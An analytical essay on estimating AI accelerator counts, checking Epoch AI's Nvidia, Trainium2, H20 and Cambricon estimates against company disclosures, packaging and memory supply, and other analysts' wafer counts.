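Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server maker. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that the servers must then reach their final owner, and that installation can take further weeks or months. A count of running chips will therefore be lower than a count of shipments for the same date, even if both are right.

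The gap between chips sold and chips installed can be large when sales are growing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was 20% of its revenue for the two years to that date. If chips took a quarter to start running, a count of installed chips would have missed about a fifth of what Nvidia sold over those two years. Epoch AI assumes a one-quarter delay at CoreWeave in early 2025, shortening to about five weeks by the end of the year because idle GPUs are expensive and CoreWeave had become faster at installing them.

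CoreWeave's total rises to about 520,000 GPUs if it includes chips the company had bought but not yet switched on. Epoch AI's text puts these waiting chips at 79,000, which would make the total 576,000. But 79,000 is probably the number of chips CoreWeave would install in the whole first quarter of 2026, and it would have held only about 40% of them at the start of the year.

A larger gap may exist at xAI, the AI developer that merged with SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based mainly on the running capacity of two data centres. Benzinga (2026) reports that an outside analyst, Gene Munster, linked SpaceX to the company that Nvidia moved into Hyperscale. If SpaceX is that company, its $18.1 billion of purchases in fiscal 2026 would equal about a million H100-equivalents at GB200 prices, after subtracting networking.

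If so, either most of those chips were in transit or awaiting power, or Epoch AI's estimate is much too low. But Nvidia hasn't named the company, and Munster's own figures don't fit SpaceX well. He put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, while Nvidia moved 6% for that quarter.

### Who owns the rest

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing power Nvidia has sold, and that roughly a quarter belongs to owners it doesn't track individually. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so that quarter is about 3.3 million.

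Electricity capacity gives a rough check on whether that many chips could exist. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put its neocloud partners' installed capacity at about 3 GW at the end of 2025. Subtracting CoreWeave leaves 2.15 GW, enough to run about 2 million H100-equivalents at CoreWeave's ratio of computing power to electricity. The other 1.3 million would belong to companies such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000, and to research laboratories and other buyers. Some would be smuggled or not yet running.

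The residual is therefore plausible, but the test would catch only a large error. If the neoclouds owned the entire residual and it was still a quarter of Nvidia's total, that total would be about 8 million. A total of 10 million would pass the test as easily as 13 million. If the 3 GW includes cooling, the neoclouds have fewer chips and the test is even weaker.

Subtracting owners' chips can also lead to bookkeeping errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its ownership data after failing to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other" (*Changelog*, 2026). The mistake had counted about 1 million H100-equivalents twice and inflated the world total by 5%.

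### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits the five hyperscalers with over 70% of the world's AI computing power, across all makes of chip, but they rent much of it to AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five developers used at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval |
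|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, about 30% of the world total of roughly 20 million, which agrees with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so adding their 2.9 million chips to those already credited to cloud companies would overstate the world total by about 15%. Chips can also be rented twice. In its August 2026 call, Nvidia attributed part of the neoclouds' growth to hyperscalers renting capacity from them, and Nvidia counts those chips outside Hyperscale.

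Spending provides another check on the conversion from power to chips. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of the year by rental prices gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending was 506,000, about a third higher than the 384,000 estimated from power, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

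The figures for Anthropic are harder to reconcile. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. The memo's figure may also be wrong, since it is one company's estimate of a competitor's capacity.

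## Tests against figures that companies disclosed

A company's own figure is a better test of an estimate than agreement between analysts, provided the estimator hadn't already used it. Nvidia and Amazon have published three totals that allow a direct comparison with Epoch AI's estimates:

| Chips | Company's figure | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, outside China, to October 2025 | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
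| Nvidia Blackwell, outside China, to October 2025 | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to early 2026 | 1.4 million | 2.5 million | 79% too high |

Two other disclosures each test one step in a calculation. Nvidia's write-down of unsold H20s tests the assumed cost of a chip, and Cambricon's annual report tests whether an estimator can separate accelerators from a company's other products.

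### Nvidia's 4 million Hoppers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an October 2025 keynote that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*. The Blackwell total counts each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) repeats the 6 million without explaining this and misprints the Hopper total as 4 billion. It adds that Nvidia earned $100 billion from the Hoppers.

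The figures' geographical scope is slightly unclear. Huang first said that they left out "China and Asia", then said that they left out only China. Epoch AI assumes the second. If Nvidia also left out the rest of Asia, its true totals were higher, and Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate was further off than it appears.

The 90% ranges for each quarter's Hopper shipments in Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to between 3.6 million and 5.1 million, which easily includes Nvidia's figure of 4 million. This match can't count as independent evidence that the method works, because Epoch AI had adjusted its prices with Nvidia's figure in mind. That month it found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than it intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been.

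Nvidia's revenue figure of $100 billion also fits poorly with its count of 4 million Hoppers. Together, they imply an average price of $25,000 per chip. But Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's quarterly accounts that Hoppers brought in about $126 billion, excluding networking, which would be about 5 million chips at that price. At Epoch AI's higher average price of about $29,000, it would be 4.3 million.

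Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia may have rounded the $100 billion, or that some of the $126 billion came from software, servers or other GPUs. The L40, the lower-grade GPU that Epoch AI ignores, could account for only $2 billion to $3 billion of the gap in 2023. Nvidia may also define product revenue broadly. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* that, according to Nvidia, a $500 billion forecast from the same keynote included networking. If the $100 billion for Hopper also included networking, the gap is even larger, because Epoch AI's figure would be around $145 billion with networking added. The $100 billion is therefore too imprecise to establish what a Hopper cost.

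### Nvidia's 3 million Blackwells

The Blackwell figure is a better test because Epoch AI doesn't report adjusting its Blackwell prices to match it. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s.

Nvidia's figure of 3 million lies just outside the estimated 90% range. Adding the upper ends for every quarter and both models gives 2.97 million. That sum is the upper end for the total only if all the errors move together, so that an undercount in one quarter is never offset by an overcount in another. If the errors were independent, the upper end would be about 2.7 million. The true upper end is probably closer to 2.97 million, because the same price assumptions affect every quarter.

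Rounding could explain part of the difference. If Nvidia had shipped 5.5 million dies and Huang rounded up to 6 million, the number of packages would be 2.75 million, within the wider range. Epoch AI considers this unlikely, since the head of a listed company would be more inclined to round sales down.

Epoch AI may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving about $8 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to 4 million, but it would add only about 200,000 Blackwells, less than half of the shortfall. Eliminating the whole shortfall this way would require moving about $18 billion and would remove 700,000 Hoppers, half of all those the model counts since October 2024. Nvidia's quarterly comments on the revenue split are too specific to allow an error that large.

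Epoch AI's estimate also depends on the mix of Blackwell products, because it uses the prices of GB200 and GB300 systems, and Nvidia also sold cheaper standalone chips. At Epoch AI's central prices, its estimate of 2.54 million Blackwells implies revenue of about $100 billion, or $39,400 per chip. If the same revenue came from 3 million chips, the average price would be $33,300. If standalone chips cost $30,000, they would have to make up about 65% of all Blackwells to lower the average that far, but Epoch AI believes that 72-GPU racks were by far the most popular form.

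The remaining explanation is that Epoch AI's prices are generally too high. An average of $33,300 is below what even the bottom of its price ranges would give, which is why the model's interval excludes 3 million. But the prices may not be that far off, because moving $8 billion from Hopper to Blackwell and cutting Blackwell prices by 9% would match both of Nvidia's totals. A pricing error is the most likely main cause, since HSBC's rack prices and Nvidia's statement about weekly rack deployments had already suggested that the price range was too high.

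A less convincing explanation is that Nvidia counted chips that had left its suppliers but not yet appeared in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 890,000 Blackwells in the third quarter of 2025, so the missing 460,000 would be nearly seven weeks of sales.

Nvidia's combined total is 7 million, and Epoch AI's is 6.8 million. The totals are close because the errors in the two generations partly cancel. This match would mislead anyone who wanted to know the computing power, because Epoch AI rates a Blackwell at about 2.5 H100s.

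### Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s

Amazon (2026) reported "1.4 million chips landed" for Trainium2 in its results of 5 February. An executive said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI interprets this as a total between 1.4 million and 1.5 million. It gives its estimate for the end of 2025 an uncertainty of about 10% either way, because the announcement came five weeks later and the meaning of "landed" is unclear.

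A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. It said it trusted its Trainium estimate least, but it noted in its data table that it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million. It gave no percentiles for these chips.

The estimate began with two Amazon data centres built for Anthropic. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, put about 1 million Trainium2s in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 300,000 in Mississippi. They then divided by the share of all Trainium2s that they thought these sites held:

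total Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of all Trainium2s

They assumed a share of about half. If the site count was right, Amazon's figure implies that the true share was 93%.

The evidence for a share of one half was weak. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity before the sites opened was about 15% of what it had at the end of 2025, so Anthropic had some chips elsewhere. Omdia estimated that Amazon had deployed over a million of its own chips in 2024, but many of those were older models. Other evidence pointed to a higher share. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew by 150% in one quarter of 2025, as the sites were coming online, so 60% of the new total was added that quarter. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer and used far more than Amazon itself did.

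You et al. concluded from the revenue growth that the sites held more than half of the rented chips. Shares from 50% to 100% give totals from 2.6 million down to 1.3 million, so their central estimate of 2.5 million was near the top of that range. A share of 75%, midway between 50% and 100%, would have given 1.7 million.

The number of chips at the sites may have been wrong as well. TrendForce reported that Project Rainier, Amazon's computing cluster for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 Trainium2s running and was expected to pass 1 million by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis also expected the largest campus to hold just under a million. But in its February announcement, Amazon still described Rainier as having "500,000+" chips. Amazon may have repeated an old figure, which would still be accurate if Rainier had a million chips. Epoch AI later lowered its estimate for New Carlisle to 714,000 and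 kept its estimate for Mississippi at about 320,000.

| Trainium2s at the two sites | Total if the share was one half | Share needed for 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (original estimate) | 2.6 million | 93% |
| 1.03 million (later estimate) | 2.1 million | 74% |
| 0.82 million (500,000 at New Carlisle) | 1.6 million | 59% |

Based on Epoch AI's later site count, the assumed share was still the larger error. But if New Carlisle had only about 500,000 chips, most of the error came from assuming that Amazon had carried out its year-end plan.

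Epoch AI has since rebuilt the data-centre model with wider assumptions. The new model gives an estimate of 1.9 million Trainium2s, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The interval includes Amazon's figure, but Epoch AI already knew that figure when it published the model, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

Morgan Stanley came much closer with a forecast based on packaging. In February 2025 it used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. You and colleagues cited a range of 1.1 million to 1.4 million and said it now looked like an underestimate. In Epoch AI's current timeline, Amazon received about 300,000 in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. The 2025 figure matches Morgan Stanley's forecast and the low end of the range.

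Some of that accuracy may be luck. Morgan Stanley forecast the number of packages made, some of which would have reached Amazon only in 2026, and a SemiAnalysis chart was used to divide Amazon's total between years. The bank also predicted 180,000 units of the next model, Trainium3, for 2025, but Amazon later wrote that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026". Even so, the packaging forecast required no assumption about Anthropic's share, and Epoch AI would have done better to give it more weight.

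In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate to 1.4 million chips. The correction removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 4% of the estimated world total. Epoch AI now takes its Trainium2 count directly from Amazon, so comparing it with Amazon's figure no longer tests the estimate.

### Nvidia's unsold H20s

Nvidia published the value, but not the number, of the H20s that US export restrictions left unsold in April 2025. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so an estimator can calculate

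unsold chips = inventory written down ÷ manufacturing cost per chip

Epoch AI uses a $1.9 billion write-down to estimate 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips, which implies a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 each. Dividing the write-down by the H20's selling price of about $11,400 would wrongly give only 167,000 chips.

The estimate depends just as much on which write-down is used. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for that quarter covered both H20 inventory and commitments to buy more supplies. Epoch AI describes its $1.9 billion figure as the inventory part alone. Dividing the full charge by $2,900 would give about 1.55 million chips, many of which Nvidia never made. If the inventory part was $2.5 billion instead, the count would be about 860,000.

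Outside reports also put the number at 600,000 to 700,000, which Epoch AI takes as support for its cost model. The match is useful if those reports came from people who had counted chips or orders, but it adds very little if they came from analysts who divided the same write-down by a similar cost.

Epoch AI's estimate of 650,000 unsold H20s implies a production rate high enough to raise some doubt. It assumes that Nvidia finished 31% of them, about 200,000, in March 2025. Nvidia was also selling around 120,000 a month, so it would have completed about 320,000 that month, more than two and a half times its sales. Nvidia may have been preparing for large Chinese orders. But part of the inventory may also have been loose memory and half-finished chips, in which case 650,000 is the number of H20s that the written-down material could have made. That figure would still be useful for estimating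 how much memory and packaging Nvidia used, but it would overstate the number of finished chips.

Chips that a company has written down may still be sold later. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, also made for China, in the second quarter of 2025. It reversed $360 million of the write-down in the fourth quarter, after it obtained export licences and sold some of the chips. An estimator who had added the whole batch to AMD's sales as "unsold production" would have counted the sold chips twice.

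### Separating Cambricon's accelerators from its cheap chips

Epoch AI uses revenue to separate Siyuan 590 accelerators from small embedded chips in Cambricon's 2025 totals. It divides 2024 revenue from embedded chips, 6.54 million yuan, by an estimated 13,901 units to get 471 yuan each. It then assumes the same price for 2025, when embedded chips brought in 3.39 million yuan:

3,393,000 yuan ÷ 471 yuan = about 7,200 embedded chips

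117,436 units sold − 7,200 = about 110,200 accelerators

The 2025 accelerator estimate changes fairly little with the assumed price of embedded chips. If they sold for half the assumed price, Cambricon sold 14,400 of them and 103,000 accelerators, which is 7% fewer accelerators than Epoch AI estimated. If it sold no embedded chips, it sold at most 117,436 accelerators, 7% more than the estimate. The price would have to be about 100 yuan for the accelerator count to be a quarter lower.

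The 2024 split is much less certain. Epoch AI treated all 25,042 units produced that year as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 units sold as embedded chips. But 13,901 is just the amount by which sales exceeded production, so that many units must have come from stock. The split is exactly right only if Cambricon made nothing but accelerators in 2024, sold all of them, and supplied every embedded chip from earlier production. If some of the units sold from stock were also accelerators, Cambricon sold more than 25,042 accelerators.

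Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 support Epoch AI's figure of 25,042. A check based on Cambricon's largest customer also supports it. That customer provided 79.1% of Cambricon's 2024 revenue, and many observers believe it was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of Epoch AI's figure, which is close to the customer's share of revenue.

That check conflicts with another part of Epoch AI's account. The average price of a Siyuan 590 rose 26% in 2025, and Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance had received a steep discount the year before. But if ByteDance provided 79% of the revenue and took 80% of the chips, it paid only about 5% less than other customers. A steep discount would have made its share of chips clearly larger than its share of revenue. The figure of 20,000 is probably rounded, so both claims could be roughly right, but the close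 match is weak evidence for the exact total.

Cambricon also sells complete servers in the same business segment as its accelerators. If its report counts a server as one unit, the number of accelerators was higher than the reported figure in both years.

### Targets that later figures can test

Several other unit figures from companies are targets. Intel said in late 2024 that it expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, but it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory midway through that year. Counting the target as shipments would almost certainly have been wrong.

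Cambricon reportedly aims to deliver 500,000 units in 2026. Epoch AI's summary table assigns all of them to the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, but the Bloomberg report it cites puts those two models at up to 300,000. Cambricon's next annual report should show how close it came to 500,000, though estimators will again have to separate out the accelerators.

Nvidia's October 2025 keynote also forecast 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, or 10 million packages, by the end of 2026, again outside China. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion, $75.2 billion, $89.0 billion and $107.6 billion for the four quarters to October 2026, a total of about $334 billion. If 20% of that was networking and the average chip sold for $43,000, the middle of Epoch AI's GB300 range, Nvidia sold 6.2 million packages in those quarters. Adding the 3 million it had already shipped gives about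 9.2 million, with two months of the forecast period left. The true number could be lower, because Rubin probably costs more than a GB300 and some of the revenue came from other products, so Nvidia is roughly on course only if both effects are small.

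## Checking the counts against each other and combining them

Companies disclose unit totals too rarely to test most estimates, so estimators usually compare one estimate with another. Two counts can differ because they cover different products, months or stages of production. Only a gap that remains after correcting for these differences can indicate an error.

Nvidia's Hopper generation in 2024, for example, has two well-documented counts. De Vries-Gao got 3.34 million from packaging capacity, while Epoch AI estimated sales of about 2.7 million from revenue and prices.

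### Hopper in 2024

The packaging count is 25% higher than the revenue-based count, but it also includes the H20, the slower Hopper chip for China. De Vries-Gao didn't subtract the H20's wafers from Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging wafers. Epoch AI estimates H20 sales separately, using the chip's own revenue share and price, so its 2.7 million covers only the H100 and H200. Its H20 estimate for 2024 is 963,000, close to the 1 million that analysts quoted by Reuters estimated. Adding the H20s brings the revenue-based count to 3.63 million, and the packaging count is 8% lower than that.

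The two counts also cover different months, because TSMC packages a chip before Nvidia sells it. Epoch AI assumes a lag of eight weeks. If sales are steady through a 13-week quarter, TSMC packaged the chips sold in the first eight weeks during the previous quarter. Those chips make up 62% of the quarter's sales, which Epoch AI rounds to two-thirds. So the chips packaged in 2024 consist of a third of those sold in the first quarter of 2024, all of those sold in the rest of the year, and two-thirds of those sold in the first quarter of 2025.

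This shift changes almost nothing for Hopper, because Nvidia sold about 690,000 in the first quarter of both years. It matters much more for a chip whose sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists Nvidia's B300 sales as 215,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and 541,000 in the third. By the same rule, TSMC packaged about 430,000 in the second quarter, twice as many as Nvidia sold.

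The last adjustment is for chips that Nvidia had made but not sold. Nvidia later wrote down some of its H20s, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that it had finished 47% of these between December 2024 and February 2025. With the eight-week lag, that means TSMC packaged about 305,000 of the written-down chips in 2024. By the same reasoning, TSMC also packaged about 70,000 of the H200s that were still unsold at the end of 2025.

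| Revenue-based count, adjusted in steps | H100 and H200 | H20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2024 | 2.67 million | 0.96 million | 3.63 million |
| Packaged in 2024 and later sold | 2.52 million | 1.11 million | 3.64 million |
| Packaged in 2024, including unsold chips | 2.59 million | 1.42 million | 4.01 million |

The packaging count of 3.34 million is 17% below the final total. That gap isn't enough to show that either count is wrong, because Epoch AI's ranges for the four quarters of 2024 add up to between 17% below and 21% above its central estimate if the errors all go in the same direction.

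The gap most likely comes from the number of wafers de Vries-Gao assigned to Nvidia. He used analysts' estimates that Nvidia received 48% of TSMC's packaging capacity, or about 158,000 wafers. He set aside 43,000 for Blackwell and assigned the remaining 115,000 to Hopper. JP Morgan put Nvidia's total at 192,000. Subtracting the same 43,000 leaves 149,000 wafers, enough for 4.32 million Hoppers at 29 per wafer. The packaging method therefore gives 3.34 million to 4.32 million Hoppers, depending on whose wafer estimate is used, and the adjusted revenue-based count falls within that range.

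The estimate of 43,000 wafers for Blackwell looks about right. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that TSMC packaged about 550,000 Blackwells in 2024, which would take 39,000 wafers at 14 per wafer.

Part of the gap may also come from the revenue side. Nvidia's disclosure suggests that Epoch AI counts about 8% too many H100s and H200s overall. Lowering the count to match would reduce the final total to about 3.8 million. The total would fall further if some of the written-down H20s were unassembled parts.

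### Chips still in stock at the end of 2025

The same adjustments are harder for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI built its component model before Nvidia had reported the next quarter's sales. It used Nvidia's inventory in January 2026 to estimate what was already in production. Each type of inventory has used up different components:

| Inventory | Value | Components already used |
|---|---|---|
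| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | Some HBM |
| Unfinished chips | $8.8 billion | Logic wafers, and for about 70% of the chips also CoWoS and HBM |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM |

The estimate that 70% of unfinished chips have reached packaging is based on how long each stage takes. A processor die spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests, so more than two-thirds of unfinished chips should have reached packaging at any moment. Epoch AI allows a range of 55% to 82%.

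Nvidia's finished goods included chips that it would not sell soon. *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites two people who said Nvidia held 700,000 unsold H200s, while Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026. Epoch AI values the 700,000 at their manufacturing cost of $3,480 each and subtracts about $2.45 billion from finished goods before converting the remaining value into a number of Blackwells.

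An estimator who doesn't subtract the value of the H200s before counting Blackwells counts the same money twice. If 75% of the finished goods were GPUs, they were worth $6.6 billion, or about $4.2 billion without the H200s. At a cost of roughly $7,500 per chip, which assumes three B300s for every B200, $4.2 billion covers about 550,000 Blackwells. Dividing the full $6.6 billion by the same cost would give 880,000 Blackwells, and the estimator would then add 700,000 H200s whose value was already included.

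Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells its other finished chips within about a quarter. Nvidia's later results support this assumption for Blackwell. Compute revenue was $60.4 billion in the quarter to April 2026, which is about 108,000 GPUs a week at $43,000 each. At that rate, Nvidia would sell the 550,000 Blackwells in about five weeks.

The assumption clearly fails for the H200s meant for China. Nvidia shipped the first of them only in the summer of 2026 (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). In November it said it would stop selling H200s there (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia may have sold some of the stock elsewhere, in which case those chips count towards 2026 sales but not 2026 production.

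Epoch AI is guessing when Nvidia made these H200s, and it acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about the timing. It assigns 45% of them, or 315,000, to the third quarter of 2025, when it estimates that Nvidia sold only 127,000 H100s and H200s. That would mean Nvidia added more than twice as many of these chips to its stock as it sold. The timing has little effect on the annual total but can move thousands of wafers between quarters.

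The other three designers need different treatment. AMD had already reported its sales for early 2026, which would count its unfinished chips again, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out. It adds finished chips still unsold in March 2026 and assigns 30% of the HBM that AMD then held as raw material to the last quarter of 2025. AMD doesn't disclose what share of its $2.5 billion of finished goods was for accelerators, so Epoch AI uses a range of 15% to 70%.

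Google's and Amazon's suppliers hold the unfinished chips, so the two companies' own accounts don't help. Epoch AI instead projects first-quarter 2026 deliveries of 441,000 TPUs for Google and 390,000 Trainium2s for Amazon. The TPU figure has a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000 and is reasonably consistent with Epoch AI's later estimates, which imply about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter.

### Do the chips fit within the supply of parts?

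Once the counts include unsold chips and have the right dates, an estimator can check whether there were enough components to make them:

share of supply used = sum of (chips made × component per chip) ÷ total supply

A result above 100% is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. The error could be in the chip count, the yield, the lag or the estimate of supply.

Epoch AI's results for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together come close to the limit in different quarters for packaging and memory:

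| Period | CoWoS used | HBM used |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |
| All of 2025 | 87% | 90% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) interprets this as a packaging shortage that eased in 2025 and was followed by a memory shortage. Packaging capacity should therefore give a good estimate of output around the start of 2025, while memory supply should give a better one at the end of the year.

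The annual totals pass the test of whether estimated use stays within supply. Epoch AI repeated the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from their ranges, and found that estimated use in 2025 exceeded supply in about 5% of runs for HBM and almost none for CoWoS.

In 2024, the four designers used about 66% of the HBM supply. Their share of the CoWoS supply depends on which of two supply figures is right. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers, or 53.4% of the total, which implies a supply of 350,000. But the midpoints of Epoch AI's year-end capacity ranges give a supply of 312,000. Nvidia, AMD and Google together used about 287,000 wafers, which is 82% of the larger figure and 92% of the smaller one, not counting Amazon's use.

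Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. In the first quarter of 2025, the unused 1% of CoWoS capacity was about 1,250 wafers, and use exceeded supply in what Epoch AI calls a "meaningful share" of the runs. The written-down H20s are much of the reason so little capacity was left. On Epoch AI's timing, TSMC packaged about 345,000 of them that quarter, using roughly 12,000 wafers, or nearly a tenth of capacity. If Nvidia had finished only half as many, the four designers would have used about 94% of capacity instead of 99%.

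The memory result for the last quarter of 2025 depends just as heavily on Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI assigns all the unfinished chips to that quarter, although Nvidia's financial year ended almost four weeks later. Some of these chips probably used memory that Nvidia received in January, so the true share for the quarter may be below 97%.

The result also depends on how the calculation accounts for the lag. In an earlier version, Epoch AI left each chip in the year of its sale and moved the supply period back instead. It found that the designers had used over 90% of CoWoS capacity, compared with 87% in the later version. The supply period covered about 600,000 wafers in the earlier version and about 645,000 in the later one. Dividing the later version's estimate of wafers used, about 560,000, by the smaller supply gives 93%, so the choice of period is enough to explain the difference.

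Passing the test is only weak evidence that a count is not too low. Unused HBM in 2025 was worth about $3.6 billion, enough for more than 800,000 extra B300s at $15 per GB. Nvidia disclosed 460,000 more Blackwells than Epoch AI had estimated. Those extra chips would have needed $1.3 billion to $2 billion of memory, so either total would have passed.

The check against HBM supply could also have missed the largest known overcount. Epoch AI originally estimated that Amazon received 2 million Trainium2s in 2025, but now estimates 1.1 million. Those 1.1 million chips used about 6% of the world's HBM. Two million would have used about 11%, raising the four designers' combined share from 90% to 95%, which is high but still possible.

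CoWoS use could exceed TSMC's capacity even if the chip count is correct, because Amkor and ASE do similar packaging. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast that the two would have capacity for 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

### Other analysts' wafer counts

Epoch AI compares the wafers implied by its chip counts with estimates from banks and research firms. Its estimates agree well with JP Morgan's for Nvidia and AMD, but not for Google:

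| Designer | Year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Difference from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 3% higher |
| AMD | 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 8% lower |
| AMD | 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 5% lower |
| Google | 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 37% higher |
| Google | 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 19% higher |

JP Morgan's figures in the Google rows are for Broadcom, which also makes chips for other customers such as Meta. Each customer's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue gives a rough estimate of its share of the wafers. Meta accounted for about 12% of that revenue in 2024, which would leave Google with about 62,000 of the 70,000 wafers, still 21% above Epoch AI's figure. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for 90% of the revenue, which would give it about 86,000 of the 96,000 wafers, only 7% above Epoch AI's 81,000. Other customers could therefore explain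 most of the gap in 2025 but less than half of it in 2024.

The rest may come from timing or from Epoch AI's assumptions about which TPUs Google bought. Another firm, Global Semi Research, estimated 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. JP Morgan hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell which assumption causes the difference.

De Vries-Gao's figures for 2024 are much lower than JP Morgan's for both Nvidia (158,000 wafers against 192,000) and AMD (33,000 against 45,000). He put TSMC's total at 327,400 wafers, which leaves about 137,000 for all other customers. JP Morgan's three figures for that year add up to 307,000, which would leave only about 20,000 of De Vries-Gao's total for Amazon and other customers. Analysts who agree on how many wafers TSMC packaged may still disagree widely about how many each customer received.

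Nvidia's share in 2025 is also uncertain. SemiMedia (2025) reported a projection that Nvidia would account for 63% of CoWoS demand that year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 58.5%. On a supply of 645,000 wafers, the difference is 29,000 wafers, or about 400,000 Blackwells. For 2026, a JP Morgan report reposted on iTiger puts Nvidia's figure at 700,000 wafers. Capacity forecasts for that year imply a total of 1.02 million to 1.2 million wafers, so Nvidia's share would be 58% to 69%, which is consistent with either 2025 figure.

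### How independent the estimates are

Agreement between two estimates is convincing only if they could have been wrong in different ways. Epoch AI's component model takes its chip counts from the sales model, which for Nvidia uses revenue and prices. If the sales model has 10% too few Blackwells, the component model will give about 10% too few wafers for the Blackwells Nvidia sold, so the two will agree even though the chip count is wrong.

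Comparing Epoch AI's wafer estimate with JP Morgan's is a better test, provided the bank worked from supply-chain reports instead of revenue. Even then, the comparison can't check the number of chips separately from the number of packages per wafer. If Epoch AI's figures for both were 10% too low, the errors would cancel and the wafer estimates would still match.

Some of the comparisons may use the same source on both sides. Epoch AI takes its ranges for TSMC's capacity partly from SemiWiki, an industry website, and also cites SemiWiki's estimates that Google and AMD accounted for 13% and 8% of demand in 2025. SemiMedia's January 2025 report gives the same capacity ranges for 2025 and 2026 and the same two percentages, though it attributes the 13% to Broadcom. All these figures probably come from one forecast, made before most of the chips existed. If the 13% was for Broadcom, it also matches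 Epoch AI's Google figure less closely than it seems to.

Adjusting a model to fit another figure can also make its estimate less independent of that figure. Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices in its model to bring its count closer to Nvidia's disclosed total, so if a later estimate agrees with Epoch's count, part of that agreement comes from Nvidia's disclosure.

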